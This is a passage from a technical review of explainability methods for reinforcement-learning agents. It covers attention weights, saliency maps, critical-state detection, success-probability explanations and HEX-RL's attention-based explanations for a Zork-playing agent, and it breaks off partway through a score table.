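| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
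| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on every task except anaemia. The diabetes result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversary for that task was itself a worse classifier than the original model (0.690 against 0.775).

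The IMDb adversary is harder to dismiss. It is a properly trained network, so the objection about replacing weights by hand doesn't apply. It classified reviews as well as the original model, with an F1 of 0.905, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Yet its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum.

A likely explanation is that the model's LSTM carries information from a word such as "brilliant" to the vector at a less informative word, and the model then attends to that vector. The model does use the vector, but an explanation that named the less informative word would be wrong. The word-by-word model can't move information between words, which would explain why the same attention weights are useless to it.

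Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training tends to put attention on words informative for the task. That makes attention a reasonable source of plausible explanations, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on a particular word. They acknowledge that their adversarially trained models should concern anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention. Jain and Wallace's warning against treating a high weight as the reason for a prediction still holds, at least for LSTM classifiers, although their altered weights exaggerated how easily attention can shift.

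The problem may be smaller when there are more possible outputs. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which failed to produce different attention on those tasks. An agent with dozens of commands might be similarly hard to imitate with different attention, though this is only an analogy.

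*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of large language models, gives another reason for caution. It examines what they do when told not to produce a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model produced the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied, so that attention did not predict whether the model would comply.

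### Testing stories about Atari agents

Saliency maps made by blurring avoid part of this dispute, because they measure how the output changes when the input changes. But people then use the maps to infer why the agent acted. A bright patch over a ghost shows only that the network is sensitive to those pixels, yet an observer concludes that the agent is running away from the ghost.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that many of the resulting explanations were subjective and impossible to falsify. According to a later summary in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), only 7% of the claims came with experimental support. Atrey and colleagues proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it with a *counterfactual*,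 a version of the game scene that changes whatever the explanation is about. They tested three types of saliency map in Atari games this way and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses to test than for explaining behaviour.

Mott and colleagues' agent often attends to the score on the screen, which they say is important for estimating future reward. One could test this by changing only the displayed digits. If only the critic's value estimate changed, the score would not be a reason for the agent's move. In Ryu and colleagues' Zork agent, the score did affect the action.

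Another way to judge a saliency map is to compare it with where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for six Atari games in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained a network to predict where an expert would look in any frame, using eye-tracking data from expert players who had played almost frame by frame so that they had time to look. They then compared the network's predictions with blur-based saliency maps of agents at different stages of training.

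The correlation between the agents' attention and the experts' rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it, along with the agents' scores. So agents learn to depend on some of the things that experts look at. But the correlation before training was already more than half the final figure. Guo and colleagues attribute this early resemblance to visual features that stand out even to an untrained network. An explanation that cites such features might sound sensible without reflecting anything the agent learned.

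They also collected the frames just before agents lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' saliency maps resembled human attention less than usual in these frames, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that the human model attended to. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps resembled human attention more than usual, and in one example the agent attended to the ghost and ran straight into it. A saliency map shows that an object influenced the action, but not in which direction. In this example, "I turned left because of the ghost" would cite the right object but mislead listeners, who would assume that the agent was trying to get away.

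Beylier and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of what saliency maps imply. They added up the saliency on each kind of object in a game and tracked the totals through training. Their "attention" is this saliency, not attention weights inside the network. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For agents trained with each of four common algorithms, saliency shifted early from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before play noticeably improved. It later returned to the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, reaching about 60% of the total, but the bricks' share stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached similar scores despite this difference.

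If the maps were right, changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN most. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and, as a control, recoloured the score display and the wall above, which altered a similar number of pixels. They measured each agent's relative change in reward over ten games. With recoloured bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were barely affected. The control change had no measurable effect on any agent.

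This evidence is persuasive because the same altered picture harmed only the agents whose maps had highlighted the bricks, and an equally large change elsewhere harmed none. Unfamiliar colours alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. But the evidence concerns whole games and doesn't establish that the bricks were the reason for any particular move of the paddle.

### A test for a single sentence

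The same design can test an explanation of one action. Take "I take the lantern because the lantern is on the trophy case", from an agent that holds a list of facts about the room. Its policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to action a in state s. The effect of removing a fact f is

D(f) = π(a | s) − π(a | s without f).

The tester computes D for the fact the sentence names, and then for a fact of the same size that it does not name, such as one with the same number of words. The sentence fails if removing the named fact lowers the probability no more than removing the other fact does.

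The action's probability is a better measure than whether the agent switches to another action, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is an effect even though the agent's choice may stay the same. The test also needs a comparison with a fact the explanation does not name, because any gap in the input can disturb a network.

Suppose that the probability of taking the lantern is 0.80. It falls to 0.30 without the fact about the lantern, to 0.78 without the fact about the sword on the wall, and to 0.35 without the fact that the trap door is open. The effects are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.45. An explanation that names the lantern passes easily if the tester compares the lantern only with the sword. But the trap door matters almost as much, and "I take the lantern because the trap door is open" would be much more informative to a listener. The tester should therefore try removing every unnamed fact, or at least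 several, and remove some in pairs in case two facts carry the same information. Replacing a fact with another believable one, such as a closed trap door, avoids the unnatural input that a deletion can create.

Even a large effect needs some interpretation, because the fact about the trophy case makes the action possible and so would pass the test for almost any agent that takes the lantern. The test also works only on facts in the current state. "Because I will need light in the cellar" refers to something that happens several steps later, so the list has no entry for it that a tester could delete.

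## Finding the states that decide success (2018–2024)

An agent's estimates of future reward take later steps into account, so they can help to find critical states, in which a wrong action would have serious consequences. For example, a self-driving car must slow down at once if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but on an empty motorway it hardly matters if the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue that people can judge a policy from what it does in just a few critical states.

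### Measuring how much a choice matters

Huang and colleagues define a critical state in two ways. One definition uses only the policy. A state s is critical if

H(π(· | s)) < t,

where H is the entropy of the policy's probabilities over actions and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers one action or a few.

The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

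max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of available actions. The left-hand side is the gap between the best action and the average one, or how much return the agent would expect to lose by choosing at random for one step.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8. The average is 9.9, so the gap between the highest Q-value and the average is only 0.1. With Q-values of 10, 2 and 1, the average is about 4.3 and the gap is about 5.7. The entropy definition leads to the same conclusion if the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. The entropy is then about 1.095 in the first state, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three actions, and about 0.004 in the second.

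Ordinary training can produce a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, even if another action is just as good. By the entropy definition, every state would then be critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward, so the agent learns to act randomly where the choice makes little difference and consistently where it matters. Even so, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can collect the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment.

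Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the Q-values instead. The return from a state varies partly because the agent could take different actions now and partly because of what happens afterwards. If we subtract the second part from the total, we are left with

SI(s) = Var_a[Q(s, a)],

which they call the state's importance. They give every action equal weight and count the top 10% of states as critical. For the two sets of Q-values above, the importance is about 0.007 and 16.2.

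The gap and the variance can rank states differently. Q-values of 10, 1 and 1 (one good action) and of 10, 10 and 1 (one bad action) both have a variance of 18, but the gaps are 6 and 3. The gap seems more useful for explaining why an agent took a particular action, because it is largest when few other actions would have worked as well.

Karino and colleagues tested their measure in a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle. The only way through was a single cell between two cliffs, and this cell got the highest importance. In Breakout, the measure marked frames in which the paddle had to move towards the falling ball, but not a frame in which the paddle was already certain to hit it.

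Using the critical states also sped up learning. Agents that took their best-known action 95% of the time in critical states, and explored more freely elsewhere, needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path through the maze. Agents that explored at similar rates overall, but without regard to critical states, needed 22,815. This is better evidence that the states matter than the pictures alone, because the measure could have picked out states that only look important to people.

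Every successful player of Zork has to pass through the cellar, which makes it a bottleneck, but a bottleneck is a critical state only if mistakes there are hard to undo. Karino and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes take a wrong turn at a bottleneck and walk back.

### When the critic is wrong

A critic's mistakes can hide a critical state. An agent that had never gone into Zork's cellar without a lantern might give every command in the dark about the same Q-value, so the gap would be close to zero even though most commands there lead to death. The same problem affects any program that filters the steps of a run by the agent's own estimates, as HEX-RL does with reward and critic value. Counting the top 10% of states as critical also creates the opposite error, because it labels some states critical even in a task where no single choice matters much.

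These errors are informative, though, to someone deciding whether to use an agent. Huang and colleagues imagine a car that treats an empty pedestrian crossing as a reason to stop but doesn't treat a person crossing the road elsewhere as critical. A passenger who knew this might refuse the ride, or accept it and be ready to brake. So a list of critical states can accurately describe what the agent has learned even when the agent is wrong about which situations on the road are critical.

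Huang and colleagues tested whether people draw such conclusions. In the first of two online studies, 72 people judged a policy for the paddle game Pong. Some saw a made-up set of critical states with at most one kind of error, and others were told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. People trusted the policy much less when it took a wrong action in a critical state. But they didn't give significantly lower ratings when the set left out a critical state or included one that wasn't critical. Missing states are hard to notice and may be the most dangerous errors. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still chose to take control in critical states that the policy could handle.

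The second study used two trained policies for steering a car on a motorway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000, crashed about once in 640 steps and failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people, split into three groups, saw both policies in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording. Those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

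People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. This may be desirable with the better policy, but their reluctance with the worse one could mean that seeing an agent handle ten difficult moments makes people trust it too much.

### Turning Q-values into a chance of success

Most people can't use a gap of 5.7 between Q-values as an explanation. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) propose replacing Q-values with the probability that the robot will complete its task after taking an action. Instead of "I went left because left has a Q-value of −0.181", the robot could say "I went left because that has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal". The researchers wrote these example sentences themselves, and their experiments compare three methods of estimating the probability.

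The *memory-based* method counts. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, it adds one to T_t(s, a). If the episode ends in success, it also adds one to T_s(s, a) for every step of the episode. The estimate is

P_s = T_s / T_t.

If the robot has gone through the right-hand door 50 times and reached its goal in 40 of those episodes, the estimated chance of success is 80%. The method needs a record of every episode and can't work when states rarely repeat, as with camera images. Its counts also include failures from early in training, so the estimate lags behind what the robot can now do.

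The *learning-based* method keeps a second table of values alongside the Q-values and updates it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)].

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose P is 0.50 for the right-hand door and 0.90 for the robot's next action. With α = 0.3, the estimate for the door rises to 0.50 + 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.62. The update has no discount factor, so a success counts equally whether it comes soon or late.

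The *introspection-based* method needs no extra memory, because it converts Q-values directly. If the only reward is R, paid on success n steps later, then Q is roughly Rγⁿ, and the robot can work out n from Q. Cruz and colleagues turn this distance into a percentage with

P̂ = (1 − σ)(½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1),

where σ is the chance that a move doesn't go as intended. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. They chose the logarithm and its constants so that the curve would resemble those of the other two methods.

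This last formula doesn't really measure probability, because its result depends on the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.9 and no randomness, each extra step to the goal lowers P̂ by about 2.3 percentage points, so an action that is certain to succeed in ten steps gets 77%.

### How well the estimates agree

In the main test, a simulated robot had to get from room 0 to a table in room 5. It could take either of two symmetrical routes, but going through a wrong door in any of the four rooms in between ended the attempt. The robot could go left, go right or stay still. Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots for 300 episodes each, first with reliable moves and then with a 10% chance that a move would go wrong.

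The three methods produced similar curves during training. The researchers used the memory-based estimate as the standard and measured the mean squared error of the other two against it. For actions in room 0, the errors were between 0.0045 and 0.0095 for the introspection-based method and between 0.0110 and 0.0178 for the learning-based one, so the estimates typically differed from the standard by roughly 7 to 13 percentage points. As a control, the researchers added random noise to a copy of the memory-based estimates. The noisy copy usually had larger errors than the two methods, but when moves were unreliable, it was slightly closer to the standard than the learning-based method for one action (0.0166 against 0.0171).

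The methods agreed less well about bad actions. In room 1, going left takes the robot out of the building and going right takes it towards the table. These are the estimates with unreliable moves after 300 episodes:

| Action in room 1 | Memory-based | Learning-based | Introspection-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 86.91% | 93.75% | 85.93% |
| Go left | 4.76% | 14.60% | 22.67% |

When the robot tries to go left, 90% of the time it leaves and the attempt ends, so its true chance of reaching the table is at most 10%. Two of the three estimates are higher than that. These errors matter most when someone asks why the robot did *not* go left, because the answer includes the less reliable number.

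Even an accurate probability of success can be the wrong explanation for a choice. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 can take a safe route that always earns a reward of 1, discounted ten times, or a shortcut that earns the same reward half the time, discounted twice, with no penalty for failure. The Q-values are 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41, so the robot prefers the shortcut. The learning-based method would correctly converge on success probabilities of 100% and 50%, but it would be false to say that the robot chose the action most likely to succeed. The introspection-based method, with σ at zero, would estimate 77% for the safe route and 80% for the shortcut. These estimates match the robot's order of preference, but both are wrong.

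The percentages can also make one of two equally good routes look better because of chance in training. After 50 episodes with reliable moves, the memory-based estimates were 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying in room 0. With unreliable moves, they were 69%, 51% and 59%. The robots preferred whichever route they happened to have explored more. Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation from early in training may seem coherent and create unwarranted trust in the robot.

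They also applied the introspection-based method to a robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images. After training, the method estimated a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. They had no memory-based estimates to compare these with. The network also applied a softmax to its outputs, which forces the four Q-values to add up to 1, although the total reward for the task can reach 3. Q-values constrained this way are probably a poor basis for estimating the chance of success.

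### How people rated the percentages

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) later studied whether people find such sentences useful. For *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, they recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who had rushed. Each person saw eight robot actions, each with an explanation that quoted either Q-values or probabilities of success, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

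| Participants | Q-value sentences | Probability sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 84 with little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 with much knowledge of machine learning | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts also slightly preferred sentences that compared two actions (7.88) to sentences about one action (7.25). The large difference in the first row is convincing, but sentences that cite a Q-value without explaining what it is are a very weak baseline. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure trust, and suggest testing comprehension in future work.

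The ratings also don't depend on whether the percentages are right. One sentence contrasted an 89.7% chance with a 95.8% chance, where the technical version gave Q-values of 0.621 and 0.744. The introspection formula converts 0.621 to 89.7%, but it converts 0.744 to 93.6% rather than 95.8%, a discrepancy that no participant could have been expected to notice.

### Learning which steps predict the result

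The methods described so far use Q-values or counts from training. Others use finished episodes to learn which steps predict the final reward. EDGE (2021) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that specifies how strongly values at different points are correlated. The model relates the time steps of an episode to one another and to the final reward, and EDGE treats the steps that contribute most to the prediction as the important ones.

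EDGE needs to know the agent's actions as well as the states. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, wanted a method that works on video alone. Their Deep State Identifier consists of two networks. A *return predictor* G estimates the return y from the frames s of an episode, and a *detector* gives each frame a weight m between 0 and 1. Training the detector minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

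1. the error of G(m ⊙ s), so that the frames it keeps are enough to predict the return
2. the sum of the weights, so that it keeps few frames
3. minus the error of G((1 − m) ⊙ s), so that the frames it leaves out are a poor guide to the return

Shi and colleagues used a similar mask to find important pixels, but this one covers moments in time. Masks chosen only by whether the selected part is enough can leave out duplicate information. If two frames carry the same information, keeping one would satisfy the first two terms, but the third penalises leaving the other out.

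Liu and colleagues tested the detector on a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The frames it selected matched those the researchers had labelled as critical with an F1 score of 80.3%, compared with 69.0% when they trained it with the first term alone. The detector gave opening an ordinary door an average weight of 67% before the agent had the key and 81% afterwards, so the importance it assigns to an event depends on what came earlier in the run. Opening the locked door got 88%. Unimportant frames still got 54%, so the contrast was not very sharp.

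Pong had no labels, so Liu and colleagues tested each method with an attack. They disturbed the agent's action in the 30 states the method ranked highest and measured how far the agent's win rate fell. It fell by 65 percentage points for EDGE, 78 for a detector trained on videos of one policy, and 86 for a detector trained on videos of several policies. For four older methods, it fell by only 20 to 30 points.

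They then attacked policies that had produced none of the training videos. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

| How the attacked policy differed | 30 random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Length of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
| Network design | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

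Disturbing random states did a lot of damage, which makes the weaker results above look poor. A detector trained on one policy did worse than random choice when applied to another, so at least some of what it had learned was specific to the first policy. Training on several policies largely solved this.

The attack is a valuable check because a step can predict success without causing it. In Pong, a frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle reliably predicts a lost point, but no action at that moment could save it. A return predictor may well rely on that frame, and masking the frame would only test whether it does. The attack disturbs the agent's actions instead, which tests whether they affect the result. Because it changes up to 30 actions in a run, it can't show which of them mattered.

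Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the difference between prediction and cause. They trained the system to distinguish two policies that both reach the ball, one of which always enters a wrong room first. The detector gave its highest weights to the frames in the wrong room. These frames identify the policy perfectly but don't explain how it reached the ball, so a program that used the weights to write "the agent succeeded because it entered this room" would be wrong.

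### Asking which actions led to a chosen condition

Final reward is often a crude way to define what needs explaining. Someone might want to know how a drone avoided a crash or how a player gained control of the centre of the board, whatever happened later. HXP (History eXplanation via Predicates) lets the user choose a condition d that was true at the end of a run and scores every action by how much it helped to bring d about. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, define the score of action a in state s as

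P(d holds after k steps | a) − average over other actions a′ of P(d holds after k steps | a′),

where the agent follows its usual policy after the first step. If the condition would hold with probability 0.6 after the agent's action, and 0.3 and 0.1 after the two alternatives, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The probabilities come from the rules of the environment and the agent's actual policy, so an inaccurate critic can't distort them. The method also compares what would happen after different actions, which avoids a return predictor's risk of confusing prediction with cause. However, it requires knowing the rules, including the probability of every outcome, which is feasible for board games but not for traffic.

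Long runs also take a lot of computation to analyse. In Frozen Lake, a game on a slippery grid, each move can have three outcomes, so 12 moves can unfold in up to 3¹² (531,441) ways. Saulières and colleagues therefore work backwards through short stretches of the run. They find the most important action in the last few steps, work out which features of the state before it made success likely, and use those features as the condition to reach in the preceding stretch.

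They illustrate this with Bob, who is not hungry at the end of the day. The most important recent action was eating, which required him to be hungry and to have a full fridge. The most important earlier action for reaching that condition was shopping. The resulting explanation is that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping and then ate. An explanation of Zork's lantern needs the same form, connecting an early action to a later one through the condition that the early action made possible.

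The results on real games were mixed. In a game of Connect4, where the aim is to line up four tokens, three of the four moves the method selected helped build the winning diagonal. The condition it derived directly from winning was general enough to be informative, but the one before it described one exact board position. Earlier moves then had importance scores close to zero, because almost nothing the agent did would lead to that position. Something similar happened in Frozen Lake. The chain of reasons can therefore become uninformative after a step or two.

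### Important states combined with saliency maps

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to show people both the important moments in an agent's behaviour and what the agent was responding to. They used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that chooses important moments based on the Q-values of the available actions, to make short summaries of agents playing Pacman. They added saliency maps to some of the summaries, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides an action's Q-value among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the Q-value.

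Participants saw either important moments or moments likely to occur in play, with or without saliency maps. They had to judge which of two agents played better and describe an agent's strategy. These tasks are a better test than usefulness ratings because an answer can be wrong.

People who saw important moments did significantly better on both tasks and were more satisfied with the summaries. Saliency maps helped people identify some aspects of what the agents relied on, but in most cases didn't significantly improve performance. Huber and colleagues tested the maps as raw heat maps, which people have to interpret themselves. A sentence naming the highlighted object might have worked better, though it would have hidden how uncertain the interpretation was.

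The study suggests that choosing the right moments contributes much to understanding an agent's general behaviour. Saulières accordingly groups critical states with methods that summarise a policy rather than those that explain single actions. Two agents could both light the lantern in Zork's cellar and have identical Q-values there. One might do so because the screen mentions darkness, and the other because the score has just risen by 25. The state would be equally critical for both, and both would have the same chance of success, so distinguishing them would require evidence about how each agent uses its input.

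## HEX-RL's step-by-step explanations from attention (2021–2022)

Peng and colleagues built HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning) to show which parts of its input a text-game agent uses. The agent stores what it has learned about the game as short facts, and its network computes attention over these facts while choosing a command. HEX-RL explains the command by turning the facts with the most attention into sentences. Because the facts are already in words, readers don't have to interpret highlighted areas of an image.

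### Turning game text into facts

HEX-RL stores its facts in a *knowledge graph*, a collection of (subject, relation, object) triples such as (player, has, lamp). Each subject or object is a node in the graph, and each relation is a labelled edge between two nodes.

The method of building the graph comes from Q\*BERT, the agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced in their paper on the grue. At every step, the language model ALBERT uses the latest game text to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "Where am I located?" and "What do I have?" It also picks attributes for each object, such as "edible", "openable" and "treasure", from a list taken from the game's code. A program then turns the answers into triples and uses the agent's moves to work out how rooms connect. If the agent goes east from the north side of the house and arrives behind it, the program adds (behind house, east,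 north of house) to the graph.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained the question-answering model on about 221,000 questions and answers from other games, then tested it on the nine games their agent would play. The model gave the exact answer 40% of the time in Zork, 37% in Library, 55% in Balances and 8% in Deephome. Peng and colleagues used the same dataset and training settings, so their graphs probably contain a similar number of errors.

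The graphs that Ammanabrolu and colleagues print from the start of Zork contain errors. The door, the mailbox, the trees and even the direction north all have the attribute "animate". When the agent opens the window behind the house, the graph instead records the boarded-up windows on the north side as open. An explanation that cited this mistaken fact would be false about the game, though it could still be faithful if the network had acted on it.

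### Two rounds of attention

HEX-RL divides the graph into four sub-graphs:

- the attributes of objects
- the objects the player is carrying
- the objects in the room
- locations and how they connect

*Graph attention networks* encode the whole graph and each sub-graph. Such a network gives every node a vector, then updates it with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, using attention to set the weights. After one update, the egg's vector contains information about whatever has an edge to it. The networks output a vector g for the whole graph and a vector g′ᵢ for each sub-graph i.

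The agent also reads the game text directly, in four parts: the room description, the game's response to the last command, the inventory and the last command. A recurrent network, which carries over some memory from earlier steps, turns each part into a vector oᵢ.

The first round of attention weights the four parts of the text:

h_text = tanh(W_o o ⊕ (W_g g + b_g))

α_text = softmax(W_l h_text + b_l)

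q = g + Σᵢ α_text,ᵢ ⊙ oᵢ

The W and b terms are numbers the network learns in training. The first line combines each part of the text with the encoding of the whole graph, so that what the agent already knows can affect which text it attends to. The symbol ⊕ means adding the same vector to all four parts, and tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. The second line turns the results into weights. The third multiplies the text vectors by their weights, position by position (⊙), and adds the products to g.

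The second round, which Peng and colleagues call *hierarchical graph attention*, does the same for the four sub-graphs:

h_graph = tanh(W_g′ g′ ⊕ (W_q q + b_q))

α_graph = softmax(W_H h_graph + b_H)

v = q + Σᵢ α_graph,ᵢ ⊙ g′ᵢ

This time the network compares each sub-graph with q, the combined summary of text and graph. The output v is the agent's full representation of its situation, and the policy and the critic both use it.

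Suppose the scores for attributes, inventory, room objects and locations are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the sub-graphs have the values 0.5, −1, 2 and 1 at one position in these vectors, their weighted sum there is about 0.33. If q is 0.9 at the same position, v is about 1.23, and most of it comes from q.

The explanations use only the weights from the second round, but these weights don't control everything that reaches the policy. Substituting the formula for q into the last line gives

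v = g + Σᵢ α_text,ᵢ ⊙ oᵢ + Σᵢ α_graph,ᵢ ⊙ g′ᵢ.

The whole graph enters through g with no attention weight over its facts, and the game text enters through the middle term. The fact that there is an egg in the nest could therefore affect the command by three routes, but the explanation covers only one. Unlike the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, HEX-RL has no attention bottleneck, so a fact with almost no attention in the second round could still have caused the command.

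The policy builds a command by first choosing a template, such as "take" followed by a blank, and then filling the blank with an object. Zork has 237 templates and a vocabulary of 697 words, which allows about 115 million combinations. A *graph mask* narrows the choice by restricting the policy to objects already in the knowledge graph.

Training uses an actor-critic method that adjusts the whole network to collect more reward. This encourages useful attention, but a high weight doesn't prove that the network needed that fact, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries illustrate. Peng and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the attention values reflect the parts of the graph "that the agent must focus on" to maximise reward.

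### From weights to sentences

To write an explanation, HEX-RL needs an attention value for each node. Peng and colleagues describe a table for each sub-graph with one row per node and several columns, called channels. They add up each row, rank the nodes by the absolute values of their totals, and keep the top k nodes with their edges.

It is unclear where the rows come from. In the equations above, each sub-graph has already become a single vector, so α_graph contains a weight for each position in that vector, not for each node. The use of absolute values is also odd, because softmax weights are never negative. The program may rank some other quantity, or keep the nodes separate for longer than the equations suggest. The paper doesn't explain this step, even though it determines which fact appears in the explanation.

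The last stage is simple. Each kind of triple has its own sentence template, filled in here with made-up examples:

| What the triple records | Example | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute of a thing | (window, is, openable) | "Window is openable" |
| Something the player carries | (player, has, lamp) | "I have lamp" |
| Where a thing is | (tree, in, forest) | "Tree is in forest" |
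| How two places connect | (clearing, east, forest) | "Clearing is in the east of forest" |

The templates can only be filled with facts from the graph, so they can't include invented ones, which is an advantage over a network that writes freely. But they have no wording that connects a fact to the command, so the listener has to work out the connection.

### "Take egg"

At step 16 of one run in Zork, the agent is up a tree. The text describes a bird's nest on the branch with a jewel-encrusted egg inside. The agent's graph includes the triples (tree, in, forest), (egg, is, interactable) and (nest, is, interactable). The agent enters "take egg", and HEX-RL explains the action as "egg is interactable".

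This sentence is true and names the right object. But as with the lantern and the sword, it doesn't show why the agent chose the egg, because the nest is interactable too. If the egg got more attention than the nest, that difference is evidence about the choice, but the sentence omits it.

The explanation also leaves out why the egg is worth taking. Taking it raises the score from 0 to 5. HEX-RL saves the score and the critic value (5.75 at this step) alongside the explanation, but an immediate explanation uses neither. The egg is also one of the game's treasures, and the graph in Peng and colleagues' diagram of the agent records it as "treasure" and "openable". "Egg is treasure" would have been a much better answer. Even if the attention picks out the right node, a ranking of nodes doesn't determine which of its attributes to mention, and that choice matters a good deal to the listener.

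### What the earlier agents could point to

Q\*BERT compresses its entire graph into one vector before choosing a command. A person can read the graph to check what the agent has recorded, but the network computes no attention weights over the facts, so nothing indicates which of them mattered. Peng and colleagues also say that Q\*BERT's policy ignores the relations between things. That claim seems mistaken, since Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe an encoder with separate weights for each type of relation.

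The two rounds of attention come from an agent called SHA-KG, which Xu, Chen and colleagues designed mainly to play better (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*, 2020). SHA-KG builds its graph with hand-written rules and a standard extraction tool instead of a question-answering model. It also has four sub-graphs, divided a little differently: the connections between rooms, the objects in the room, the inventory, and everything without a link to the player.

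SHA-KG computes many attention values for each sub-graph. To get a single figure for each one, Xu and colleagues added up its 25 largest values and applied a softmax to the totals. In one example from the game Ztuu, the sub-graph of objects in the room had the highest score. The agent then entered "lower implement" and earned a reward. The room description, the game's last response and the previous command all contained the word "implement".

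This kind of evidence can support "the agent attended to the objects in the room", but not a particular fact about one of them. Xu and colleagues also highlighted the three nodes in each sub-graph that got the most attention from the graph attention networks, though they acknowledge that these networks serve mainly to encode the graph. Highlighted nodes come closer to an explanation, but the node "implement" alone doesn't show whether the agent was carrying the implement, had just found it or knew it could move.

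The choice of 25 is also a problem. Xu and colleagues tried other ways of combining the values, including using the ten largest and using all of them, and kept the one they found interpreted the process best. This selects for explanations that make sense to people, and combining the same values differently might have ranked another sub-graph first.

HEX-RL goes further by attaching edges to the nodes and writing out whole triples. Its sub-graphs also distinguish attention to the egg among the attributes from attention to the egg among the objects in the room. But it still ranks nodes rather than edges. If the egg is both a treasure and openable, a high attention value for the egg doesn't show which fact the network used.

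### How well HEX-RL plays

People often worry that an agent built to be explainable will perform worse. Peng and colleagues tested this on nine games from Jericho, a standard collection of text games for testing agents. They trained each agent five times and recorded its average and best scores over the last 100 episodes.

The main version of HEX-RL gets an extra reward for adding new facts to its graph, which encourages it to explore. The table compares this version with Q\*BERT. It includes the Q\*BERT averages that Ammanabrolu and colleagues originally published, because these differ from the averages in Peng and colleagues' paper.

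| Game | Maximum | HEX-RL average | Q\*BERT average (Peng) | Q\*BERT average (Ammanabrolu) | HEX-RL best | Q\*BERT best (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork | 350 | 30.2 | 35 | 33.6 | 40 | 35 |
| Library | 30 | 13.8 | 18 | 10.0 | 21 | 18 |
| Detective | 360 | 276.9 | 274 | 246.1 | 330 | 310 |
| Balances | 51 | 10.0 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
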